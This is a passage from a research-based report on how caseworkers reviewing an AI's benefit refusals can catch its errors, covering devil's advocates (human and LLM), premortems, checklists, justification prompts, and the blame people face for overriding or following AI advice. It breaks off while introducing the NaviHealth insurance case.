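The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether the advocate's actual beliefs mattered. An accomplice typed the same scripted comments on a management problem in every condition, and participants then suggested solutions. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions, but none of the three kinds of devil's advocate did, even when participants knew the advocate believed her argument.

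This last result is puzzling because the participants knew that this advocate agreed with her own arguments, so they had as much reason to take her seriously as the sincere dissenter. They had no grounds to assume that she would object to anything, which is an obvious reason to discount a devil's advocate. Nemeth suggests that people treat role-players differently, partly because they can't persuade a role-player to change position. Participants may also have seen the objections as a formality to sit through.

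Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied how groups search for information, which is closer to a reviewer's work. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all members favoured the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Genuine disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Confidence partly explained the difference, presumably because people feel less sure when they know a colleague disagrees.

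Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a hiring decision, with the relevant facts divided among the members. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members started with different preferences did better, even if nobody had initially favoured the right candidate. However, a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus on a similar task found no benefit from disagreement.

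Most of these findings are compatible, because devil's advocacy can be worse than real dissent and still better than none. But Schweiger's managers reported rethinking their assumptions, while the participants in Nemeth's first experiment defended their original views. This conflict may arise because the business procedure requires people to answer the critique and revise their plan, whereas Nemeth's participants could read the comments and carry on. If so, an office should require its reviewers to respond to an objection instead of just showing it to them. This explanation is a guess, and neither of Nemeth's experiments measured whether people reached correct decisions.

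### Methods for one reviewer

A caseworker with 12 minutes per file cannot convene a group. The simplest substitute is to **consider the opposite**, which means looking for reasons the answer might be wrong. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, call it a widely successful way to reduce biased judgement. In the studies they review, people were less overconfident about trivia answers when they listed reasons they might be wrong, and relied less on an anchor when they considered why it might be inappropriate. In another study, people estimated quantities such as the weight of a piano more accurately when they averaged their own guess with the guess they imagined someone who disagreed with them would make.

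The evidence is broad, but it may not carry over to yes-or-no decisions. One explanation from Axt and To is that people who imagine the opposite settle on an answer in between, which is often an improvement when estimating a weight. A caseworker deciding whether to refuse an application has no answer in between. Imagining the opposite might make them less sure of every refusal, right or wrong, which would raise both the catch rate and the false-challenge rate.

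In a related method, considering an alternative, the reviewer looks for any other plausible explanation. In one experiment that Axt and To describe, people judged the evidence on whether risk-takers make good firefighters more accurately after explaining two possible answers than after explaining one. A follow-up suggested that this works only if the alternative is believable. A caseworker should therefore look for a specific innocent explanation of a suspicious payment rather than imagine that the whole file might be wrong.

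In a **premortem**, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and the team collects the reasons and changes the plan. A caseworker working alone could do the same by imagining that a tribunal has overturned a refusal and listing the likely grounds.

The case for premortems rests mostly on experience with project planning, and on experiments that counted the reasons people gave or measured their confidence. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for considering the opposite, and none of it directly shows whether premortems help people catch AI errors. In the closest test, the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who imagined a failed step accepted more flawed outputs than people who looked for assumptions. But the first group imagined the consequences of one failure,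 whereas people doing a premortem imagine the causes.

The investment firm Finchwood Capital uses a more demanding version. After the firm has decided to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then defends the memo under questioning. In an interview by Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. This is only one firm's practice, with nothing to compare it against. The benefits office could not spend several days on each file, but it might use this method before letting the AI approve a whole class of applications without review.

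### Language models as devil's advocates

A program can write an objection to every file in seconds, and it has no standing among colleagues to lose. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, now several generations old, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups of people recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw an AI system's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and gave a final answer. The majority answer became the group's decision.

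The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the AI's training data. Its predictions were right for 66% of all defendants in a test set but only 48% of defendants like those left out. The devil's advocate opposed either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view. It either asked questions only at the start or responded throughout the discussion.

A devil's advocate that opposed the group's majority made no significant difference to how well groups used the AI. One that opposed the AI helped when it kept responding, but mainly with the kinds of defendants the AI had been trained on. Reviewers most need help with other kinds. The version that only asked opening questions made groups slightly less likely to reject correct predictions, mainly for defendants unlike those in the training data, but this result was marginal.

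Participants who worked with the most effective devil's advocate gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, although their groups performed best. An organisation that used satisfaction surveys to choose a devil's advocate would therefore have rejected the most effective one.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and let it stay silent. In 138 groups of three, members chose the best of three job candidates from scattered facts. The model did not know which candidate was best. After new messages, it scored from 0 to 100 how much the discussion would benefit from a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate, and it intervened only if the highest score was above 70. The score for a devil's advocate rose when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives.

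The share of groups that unanimously reached the right decision was 32.6% without the model and 56.5% with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Most participants who had the model saw a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the objections.

The measure may also overstate how much the model helped groups discover the answer. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some groups, the model may only have persuaded a hesitant third member to agree with the other two. It probably had both effects, because groups that it addressed together also shared more of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

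This experiment tested a discussion aid rather than a review of AI decisions, because no AI recommended a candidate. More text does not necessarily help people who do review AI recommendations. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice, and some also saw a language model's analysis, either all at once or piece by piece. Neither version significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

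### Senior and junior reviewers

A program might also help a junior caseworker who disagrees with the AI and with three senior colleagues. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in 12 groups at UNIST, a South Korean university. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. Groups chose a person to promote in one task and a contractor in another, once without AI and once with a model that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

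People were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the model took part. On a seven-point scale, juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Their feeling that they could speak safely rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but this increase and a small rise in everyone's workload could be due to chance.

The same team had also designed a system that would present a junior's private objection as the model's own. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argued that this would make juniors feel safer. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) then compared this mediation with ordinary AI counterarguments in a study of 96 people in 24 groups. The table gives juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

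| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI passes on junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Pushed to the margins | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Mediation backfired because juniors felt less safe and more rushed, although they wrote somewhat longer messages. They had to follow the discussion while composing private messages, then wait up to eight turns for the model to post them. Some then watched the seniors dismiss their ideas, which they could have defended if they had spoken openly. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

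Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI. The 2026 study also probably includes the 12 groups from 2025, because juniors' safety ratings with AI counterarguments have the same average (4.08) and spread (2.15) in both studies, and their outcome ratings match too. If so, the evidence that AI counterarguments help juniors comes from one small experiment.

Neither study could show whether decisions improved, because the tasks had no right answer. In the later study, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preferences. A devil's advocate can apparently make a discussion more pleasant for juniors without giving them much influence. Whether staff feel free to disagree depends far more on how their managers respond to disagreement than on having a devil's advocate.

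### When the critic always objects

The senior who ignored the AI had good reason to, because a critic that objects to every answer doesn't help reviewers tell which ones are wrong. Reviewers will probably learn to skip its objections, as they do with routine permission prompts. If they keep reading, a fluent critic may persuade them to reject correct answers. That risk is greater with newer models, which argue better than GPT-3.5.

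The rule for when a program objects affects how many wrong recommendations it flags and how long the office's caseworkers spend checking its objections. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations in a week, 40 of them wrong, and each objection takes a caseworker five minutes to check. A program that objects to every recommendation creates about 83 hours of checking. A second version objects only when it finds a specific problem, which happens with 20 wrong recommendations and 48 right ones, so checking takes just under 6 hours. A third version must also cite a page and a rule, and other software discards any objection whose citation it cannot find. This removes 2 objections to wrong recommendations and 24 to right ones, which reduces checking to 3.5 hours.

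| The program objects | Objections to wrong outputs | Objections to right outputs | Hours to check | Most bad objections the reviewer can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everything | 40 | 960 | 83 | 3% |
| When it finds a problem | 20 | 48 | 5.7 | 31% |
| When it can cite a page and a rule | 18 | 24 | 3.5 | 56% |

The last column shows the share of bad objections reviewers can accept before they add more errors than they remove, assuming they accept three-quarters of the good objections and override the AI whenever they accept one. A program that always objects would do harm if it persuaded reviewers in just one of every thirty cases where the AI was right. With the selective versions, reviewers can accept a much larger share of bad objections before errors increase, but these versions miss at least half of the wrong recommendations. When the program raises no objection, the screen should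 therefore show only that it found none.

**Choosing when to object** is difficult. The model in the experiment by Córdova and colleagues objected when people agreed too quickly, but quick agreement is a sign of weak discussion, and the answer may still be right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave people reasons for or against its answer, depending on how much they trusted it. When trust was very low or very high, people's decisions were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% without the adjustment. Each condition had only 30 people, and the figures combine both kinds of adjustment, so the counterarguments may have contributed little. For a benefits office, problems in the case file seem a better reason to object than the reviewer's level of trust in the AI.

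An objection to the AI's answer should cite specific evidence that the reviewer can check, so that it doesn't persuade by wording alone. For example, the reviewer can check "page 6 labels this payment a loan repayment" against the file, whereas "the applicant's circumstances may be more complex" could apply to any file. A program assigned to argue against the answer should read the original documents and preferably use a different model from the one that made the recommendation. The reviewer also has to check the rule the objection relies on, because a true citation can still support a bad argument.

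**A second reviewer who judges independently** comes closest to authentic dissent. This person reads the file without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's, and objects only if they disagree. Their disagreement is sincere, and it is informative because they would have stayed silent if they had agreed. But it doesn't prove the AI wrong. In the earlier example, caseworkers who disagreed with the AI were right on only 24 of 108 files, so they would still have to check the documents before overriding it.

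A second review takes another 12 minutes per file. Reviewing all 1,000 files again would take 200 hours a week, while reviewing 40 would take eight. The office could use second reviewers for refusals that would do serious harm if wrong, and a program to look for objections to the rest.

### One refusal, argued from both sides

Suppose an applicant with one child earns €1,700 a month, and the income limit for a household of two is €2,000. Her bank statements also show €500 arriving from her brother each month. The AI counts this as income and recommends refusal. The caseworker, who judged the case first, also chose "refuse", so there is no disagreement to prompt a closer look.

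The office's program now receives the file, the regulation and the proposed refusal, but not the AI's reasons. It must look for grounds for reversing the decision, cite a page and a rule for each, and report "no objection found" if there are none. It drafts two objections. The first, that the applicant may have high childcare costs, cites no page, so the software discards it. The second is that the April transfer on page 6 has the reference "repayment 4 of 12", and the regulation counts regular gifts as income but not loan repayments.

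The caseworker opens page 6 and finds the reference. The reference alone doesn't justify approval, because the brother could have typed anything. Arguing for the rival decision helps here because it leads to another check. If the payments repay a loan in 12 instalments of €500, the applicant should have lent the brother about €6,000 before January, whereas gifts would give no reason to expect an earlier payment to him. The caseworker asks for last year's statements, which show a €6,000 transfer to the brother in December. The household's countable income is therefore €1,700, and the caseworker overrides the refusal.

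If the statements had shown no such transfer, the caseworker could have asked the applicant whether she had lent the money in cash and whether a written agreement existed. If she had no evidence of a loan, the refusal would probably have stood. Checking the objection would have taken some time and delayed the applicant's case, but it would not have led the caseworker to reject a right answer.

If the program had found no objection, a second caseworker could still have caught the mistake. Someone who read the file without knowing about the proposed refusal might have noticed the reference on page 6 and chosen "approve". The two caseworkers would then have had a real disagreement, and last year's statements would have settled it.

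## Writing checklists and justification questions for reviewers

In the last example, the office avoided a wrong refusal only because someone looked at the reference on a bank transfer. A checklist can make that a routine step, with an item such as "Copy the payment reference of each repeated deposit that is not wages". But a checklist can also be useless if it has items such as "I have reviewed the file", which a caseworker can tick without opening the file.

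### What a checklist can do

Checklists mainly prevent omissions. A caseworker who knows that loan repayments do not count as income may still forget to look for them at the end of a long day. A checklist also sets when work pauses for a check, such as just before a refusal letter goes out, so nobody has to decide to pause. It can also give people permission to stop. A surgical checklist from a Boston children's hospital, reproduced in Relias Media's *Pediatric Surgical Safety Checklist*, includes the line "STOP! Any concerns with proceeding?", so a nurse who speaks up then is following the procedure rather than interrupting the surgeon.

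A checklist cannot replace knowledge. A reviewer who has never learned the rule on loans will copy "repayment 4 of 12" into the box and refuse the application anyway. A checklist also does little to expose errors its author did not foresee.

People using a read-do list read each item and then do it. With a do-confirm list, they work from memory, then stop to check that they have done everything. Surgical teams mostly use do-confirm lists, which work for a sponge count because the team can see the sponges. But a reviewer who confirms "I checked the income" is only reporting what they remember doing. Reviewers therefore probably need a read-do list for searching the file, and a short confirmation before any step that is hard to undo. This is an inference, since none of the studies below compared the two kinds of list.

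### The surgical evidence

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

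The results for individual hospitals suggest why. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of the surgery fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Staff there had often missed an important step, which is the problem checklists are best suited to. At another hospital, teams already completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also required introductions and briefings, so better communication may have helped. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, or something else may have changed in those months. The study had no comparison group that could distinguish between these explanations.

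Ontario provided a much larger test when it began publishing how often each hospital used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations before the change with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but either difference could be chance. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise. Checklists may have helped a little, but Ontario clearly did not get the near-halving that the eight hospitals reported.

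Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations at first and at least 98% later, but Urbach and colleagues suspect that teams often did not carry it out properly. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach also suggested that a mandate may achieve less than a programme hospitals choose for themselves. The province did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, so poor preparation is at most part of the explanation.

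A randomised trial produced better results. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where teams used all three parts of the checklist. Teams may have skipped it in the most difficult operations, which would exaggerate its benefit. But complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points when the researchers counted every operation after the checklist was introduced, including those where teams skipped it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

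Meta-analyses do not resolve the disagreement. *Safety of surgery*, an appraisal of them, found that they agree on a fall in complications and deaths, but it rated confidence in them "critically low" because their methods are weak.

### Ticking an item without doing it

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, reviewed video of 45 operations in Copenhagen. Staff had ticked 89% of the checklist items in the patients' records but had dealt with only 47% aloud at the right time. They may have checked some of the others silently, but the whole team is meant to hear each check.

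*Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?* (2013) reports that surgical teams in Geneva held the checklist pauses 99% of the time, but a second person validated every item in only 13% of the checks before incision and 3% of those at the end. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports that teams in 294 observed British operations attempted the check before incision 87% of the time and the final check only 9%. By the final check, the operation is over and people want to leave. A confirmation list at the end of a benefit review comes at a similar moment, when the caseworker has already decided and has more files to review.

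Some hospitals have improved how staff use the checklist. Singapore General Hospital investigated a series of adverse events and found, according to HealthXchange, that staff did not know the reasons for the checklist and sometimes just ticked the boxes. A children's hospital described by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations over two years by adapting the checklist with its staff, clarifying the definitions and standardising how teams carried it out. New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission recommends replacing the paper form with a wall poster that guides the team's discussion. A benefits office can apply the lessons from the two hospitals, but a caseworker working alone has no team to hold that discussion with, so the checklist answers have to show that the caseworker looked at the case.

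### Checklists for diagnosis

Surgical checklists mostly cover actions, but a reviewer has to judge whether a conclusion is right, which is closer to diagnosis. Medical researchers distinguish general checklists, which remind people how to think ("Consider alternatives"), from content checklists, which list specific possibilities for the problem at hand.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 90 medical students each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. One group only gave a diagnosis. Another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third did the same with a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses in front of them. The researchers left the right diagnosis off the checklist for half of that group's cases, and had warned the students that it might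 be missing.

| What students had | Right diagnosis | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to list and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |

The content checklist helped students a great deal when it included the answer. When it did not, they were right slightly less often than students without a checklist, a difference that could be due to chance, but they were significantly more confident. Similarly, if an office's checklist leaves out the mistake the AI has made, a caseworker who finds nothing wrong may approve the refusal more confidently than they would have without a checklist.

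These figures also give a rough idea of how complete a list has to be. If it contains the right answer in a share *q* of cases, students using it are right at a rate of

0.75*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*)

This beats no checklist when *q* is above about 19%, and the general instruction when *q* is above about 31%. The exact thresholds would differ for caseworkers, but they suggest that a short list of the most common errors can be worth having even if it misses many others.

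General reminders have worked less well. The students who had to list alternatives did not do significantly better than those who only gave a diagnosis. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes several studies in which telling doctors to slow down took more time or made no difference to accuracy, and another in which a tool for spotting their own biases did not reduce errors in reading heart tracings. Structured reflection helped hospital residents with complex cases but made medical students less accurate, perhaps because reflection only helps people who know enough to find something wrong.

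Content checklists do not always work either. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, a list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference. The closest match to an AI review is a study included in the systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*. Experts in that study used a checklist to verify a cardiology diagnosis, and their accuracy improved. This is encouraging, but it is one study, and the experts were not checking an AI.

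### Reasons for overriding and reasons for accepting

Many review screens also prompt the reviewer for a justification. The software can require a reason for overriding the AI, accepting its answer, or both. Requiring one only for overrides is common, since overrides are unusual and someone may want to look into them later.

Requiring a written justification only for overrides makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes three minutes of writing, a caseworker with doubts about five files in a day can save 15 minutes by accepting all five. Overriding is also riskier for the caseworker, because it leaves a written argument that a manager can criticise, while accepting leaves no such record.

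A trial of antibiotic prescribing shows how strong this effect can be. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) asked some doctors to type a justification whenever they prescribed antibiotics for infections that antibiotics do not help. The justification went into the patient's record, and if the doctor left the box empty, the record showed that none had been given. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among these doctors, and from 24.1% to 13.1% among doctors who received none of the trial's interventions. Discouraging these prescriptions was useful because they were nearly always a mistake. Requiring reviewers to justify overriding an AI decision could also discourage correct overrides, which the review is meant to produce.

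Discouraging overrides can therefore reduce errors or increase them. In the office's first example, reviewers overrode 20 wrong recommendations and 30 right ones, which left 50 errors. If the reason box deterred 20 of the mistaken overrides and 5 of the correct ones, 35 errors would remain. If it deterred 5 mistaken overrides and 15 correct ones, 60 would remain. Errors are likely to fall if reviewers give up because they have no good grounds, and to rise if they give up because they have no time. The number of overrides falls in both cases, so the office could not tell from that number which had happened.

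People who are required to give a reason often enter an uninformative one. In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle and colleagues (2007) studied about 292,000 dismissed warnings at six US medical centres for veterans. Prescribers had to enter a reason before they could override the most serious warnings, but 53% of the responses were categorised as "no reason provided", and only 20% were useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders. Other common entries were that the patient already took both drugs or that someone was monitoring them. Many of these prescribers may have been right to dismiss the warning, but their entries do not show it. The requirement evidently did not stop people from overriding the computer, perhaps because they saw so many warnings that they filled in the box by reflex.

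Requiring a reason only for accepting the AI's recommendation would push reviewers toward rejecting it. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, nearly all the reasons reviewers type would be for accepting correct decisions, and some reviewers might send files back to avoid the typing. Requiring a reason for both accepting and rejecting removes the imbalance, but reviewers could fill the records with "agree with recommendation".

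It would be better to ask every reviewer for the same short finding before the "accept" and "override" buttons appear. For example, reviewers could enter the regular monthly pay on the payslip and the page that shows it. Agreeing and disagreeing would then take equal effort, and software could compare the finding with the file. If this added one minute per file, the office's two caseworkers could review about 225 files a week instead of 240. None of these studies tested this arrangement, so the office would have to test whether it catches enough errors to justify the lost time.

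### Choosing the questions

The items should come from the AI's past mistakes. Suppose the office examines 100 wrongful refusals. In 38, the AI had counted a one-off payment as regular income. In 24, it had counted loan repayments or transfers between the applicant's own accounts. In 16, it had used an out-of-date household size, and the other 22 had scattered causes. Three questions would cover 78% of these errors, well above the rough thresholds from the diagnosis experiment. A fourth question for the next most common cause might add only two or three percentage points, and caseworkers would have to answer it on every file.

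Harvard School of Public Health, announcing the eight-hospital results, said that checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in real use. The Copenhagen hospital had expanded its version to 28 items, and staff dealt with fewer than half of them aloud. The length may not have caused this, since teams elsewhere also skipped parts of shorter lists. But longer lists also take more time. At 20 seconds per item, each extra question adds 80 minutes a week for 240 files.

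Each question should have an answer in the file. A caseworker may answer "Is the applicant's situation unusual?" with a guess, but has to check the file to answer "What is the date of the newest document that lists the household?" If only the applicant can answer a question, the item should include a note to that effect and let the caseworker put the decision on hold.

The wording of a question matters because reviewers can answer "yes" without checking anything. The Copenhagen records contained ticks for many items that nobody had mentioned, and a box that required an amount or a date would have been harder to fill in without looking. Reviewers can still copy the figure from the AI's explanation, so the software should hide the recommendation while it shows the questions. This also provides some of the benefit of requiring a first judgement.

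The office should also replace items as the AI changes. If an update stops the AI from counting back pay but makes it misread pay dates, the old list will direct attention to the wrong place and may falsely reassure reviewers, as the incomplete list of diagnoses did. The office could repeat its count of wrong refusals every three months and after every model update. It should not drop an item just because reviewers have found nothing with it lately, since the mistake may be rare but serious. It could instead test whether the new model still makes the mistake by running it on old files likely to cause it. Changing the wording and order of items might also slow habituation, but there is little evidence for this.

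### Rewriting a weak list

The left column shows a plausible first attempt at a checklist for AI-recommended refusals. The right column shows a version based on the office's count of past errors.

| Weak item | Stronger item |
|---|---|
| 1. Have you reviewed the whole file? | 1. Enter the regular monthly pay on the latest payslip, leaving out one-off payments. Give the page. |
| 2. Is the income figure correct? | 2. For each repeated deposit that is not pay, copy the payment reference and mark it as income, not income or unclear. |
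| 3. Have you considered that the AI may be biased or wrong? | 3. How many people does the newest household document list, and what is its date? |
| 4. Does the AI's explanation make sense? | 4. Which one fact does the refusal depend on, and which page proves it? If no page does, choose "hold" and ask the applicant. |
| 5. If you disagree with the AI, explain why. | 5. Choose "refuse", "approve" or "hold", and cite the page and rule that decided it. |

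With the first change, reviewers enter a figure instead of attesting to their effort. In the earlier case of a family with €400 of back pay, a caseworker could have ticked "yes" to the first four weak items and still refused the family. With the stronger list, the caseworker enters €2,250, and the software shows that the AI used €2,650.

The weak second item asks whether a total is correct, which the caseworker could confirm by adding up the same wrong deposits as the AI. The new item asks about each deposit separately, which would have brought up "repayment 4 of 12" in the case of the applicant and her brother. Without the "unclear" option, a caseworker who was unsure would have to guess between the other two.

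The third item was a general reminder to think, which is the type of item with the weakest evidence. Its replacement targets the outdated household sizes that caused 16 of the 100 errors. Asking for the date makes it harder for reviewers to copy the number from the application form without looking for a newer document.

The fourth weak item directs the caseworker to the AI's rationale, which may read well even when the answer is wrong. In the new version, the caseworker states what the refusal is based on after the software reveals the recommendation. This is the only item that might expose one of the 22 errors with scattered causes. It also lets the caseworker put the case on hold. The "hold" button should be as easy to use as the other two buttons, because a caseworker who has to find a separate form will probably refuse instead.

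The last change removes the extra work of disagreeing with the AI. Caseworkers must cite a page and a rule whichever button they choose, so accepting a refusal takes as much justification as overriding it. The citation also gives applicants something specific to contest if they appeal.

Before adopting the list, the office should have a few caseworkers try it on old files while someone watches. If two careful people give different answers to the same item, its wording is unclear. If they answer correctly and still approve incorrect refusals, they may not know the rules well enough, and training would help more than another question.

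## Making disagreement with the AI safe and expected

A good checklist can help a caseworker find the AI's mistake, but the caseworker still has to override the AI, and some will approve the refusal anyway. A manager can blame a wrong override on the caseworker alone, but a caseworker who approves a wrong refusal can say they followed the AI's recommendation.

Suppose a caseworker expects three times as much trouble for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance. To keep the expected trouble as low as possible, they should override only if

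*chance that the AI is wrong* > *trouble for a wrong override* / (*trouble for a wrong override* + *trouble for a wrong acceptance*)

The right-hand side is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. If both mistakes caused equal trouble, it would be 50%. So a caseworker who is 70% sure the AI is wrong will still approve its answer, and if their judgement is sound, seven in ten of those approvals will be mistakes. Reminding them to look more carefully won't help much, because they already think the answer is probably wrong.

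### Blame for shared and lone mistakes

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear is reasonable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged imaginary lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

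Telling participants how often the AI missed abnormalities reduced the 50% to about a third, which further protected the radiologist when both made the same mistake. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says people who know the AI makes errors also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

Blame also depended on when the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up with 282 people. Nearly 75% blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Recording a first judgement may therefore protect reviewers from blame, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

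*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the AI's advice from that of the treatment. The 2,808 participants read about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy harmed her, and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the physician's decision had been. In two versions, the physician gave the same unusual dose. US adults rated that decision 5.16 when the AI had recommended the dose and 4.74 when it had recommended the standard one. German physicians, who advise courts in such cases, made a similar distinction, but German laypeople did not. So the AI's agreement can make the same treatment look modestly more reasonable.

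These are all judgements about imaginary cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied real decisions by bail judges in Kentucky. The judges could already see a score for each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to demand money bail when the risk was low or moderate. The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, but Albright estimates that it increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. She argues that judges felt safer being lenient because some of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on whoever designed the recommendation. Her data fit that account but cannot show what the judges were thinking.

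A person who follows an AI's advice can still be blamed for the outcome. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people punished someone who followed advice about equally whether it came from an AI or a human, although they assigned slightly less responsibility to the AI adviser than to the human one.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

Being overruled in public can also change which mistakes people make. In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, then showed the result on a stadium screen, and a wrong call was reversed in front of the crowd.

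*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' original calls in 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed in both groups. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called "in" was 8.6 percentage points higher with review, up from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called "out" was 4.1 points lower with review.

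The two mistakes have different consequences. If officials call a ball "in" and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is usually settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials seem to have avoided this more awkward reversal, even though it meant being reversed more often. Challenges corrected 34% of their mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of their mistaken "out" calls.

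After a public reversal, officials also tended to shift their later close calls in the same match away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and they shifted further when the mistake had been an "out" call. Their accuracy did not get worse overall. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, though this difference could be due to chance.

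Almog and colleagues cannot tell whether embarrassment, learning or a wish to avoid arguments caused these changes. Tournaments also did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Although benefits caseworkers check the machine, rather than being checked by it as in tennis, they could face the same pressure if a manager reversed their mistaken overrides in a team meeting and never mentioned their mistaken acceptances. They could become more reluctant to override, and the change might not show in the total number of errors. However, Almog and colleagues cite an experiment in which concern about their image led people to disregard an AI's recommendations. Whether visibility makes reviewers defer to the AI or override it probably depends on which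 mistake would embarrass them more.

### Managers who favour the machine's answer

Sometimes managers make clear to staff what they want. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Finalist* reproduces their stories. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with 6 million others in its database and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. Case managers assemble the patient's records and can recommend a longer stay, and a physician makes the final decision about payment.

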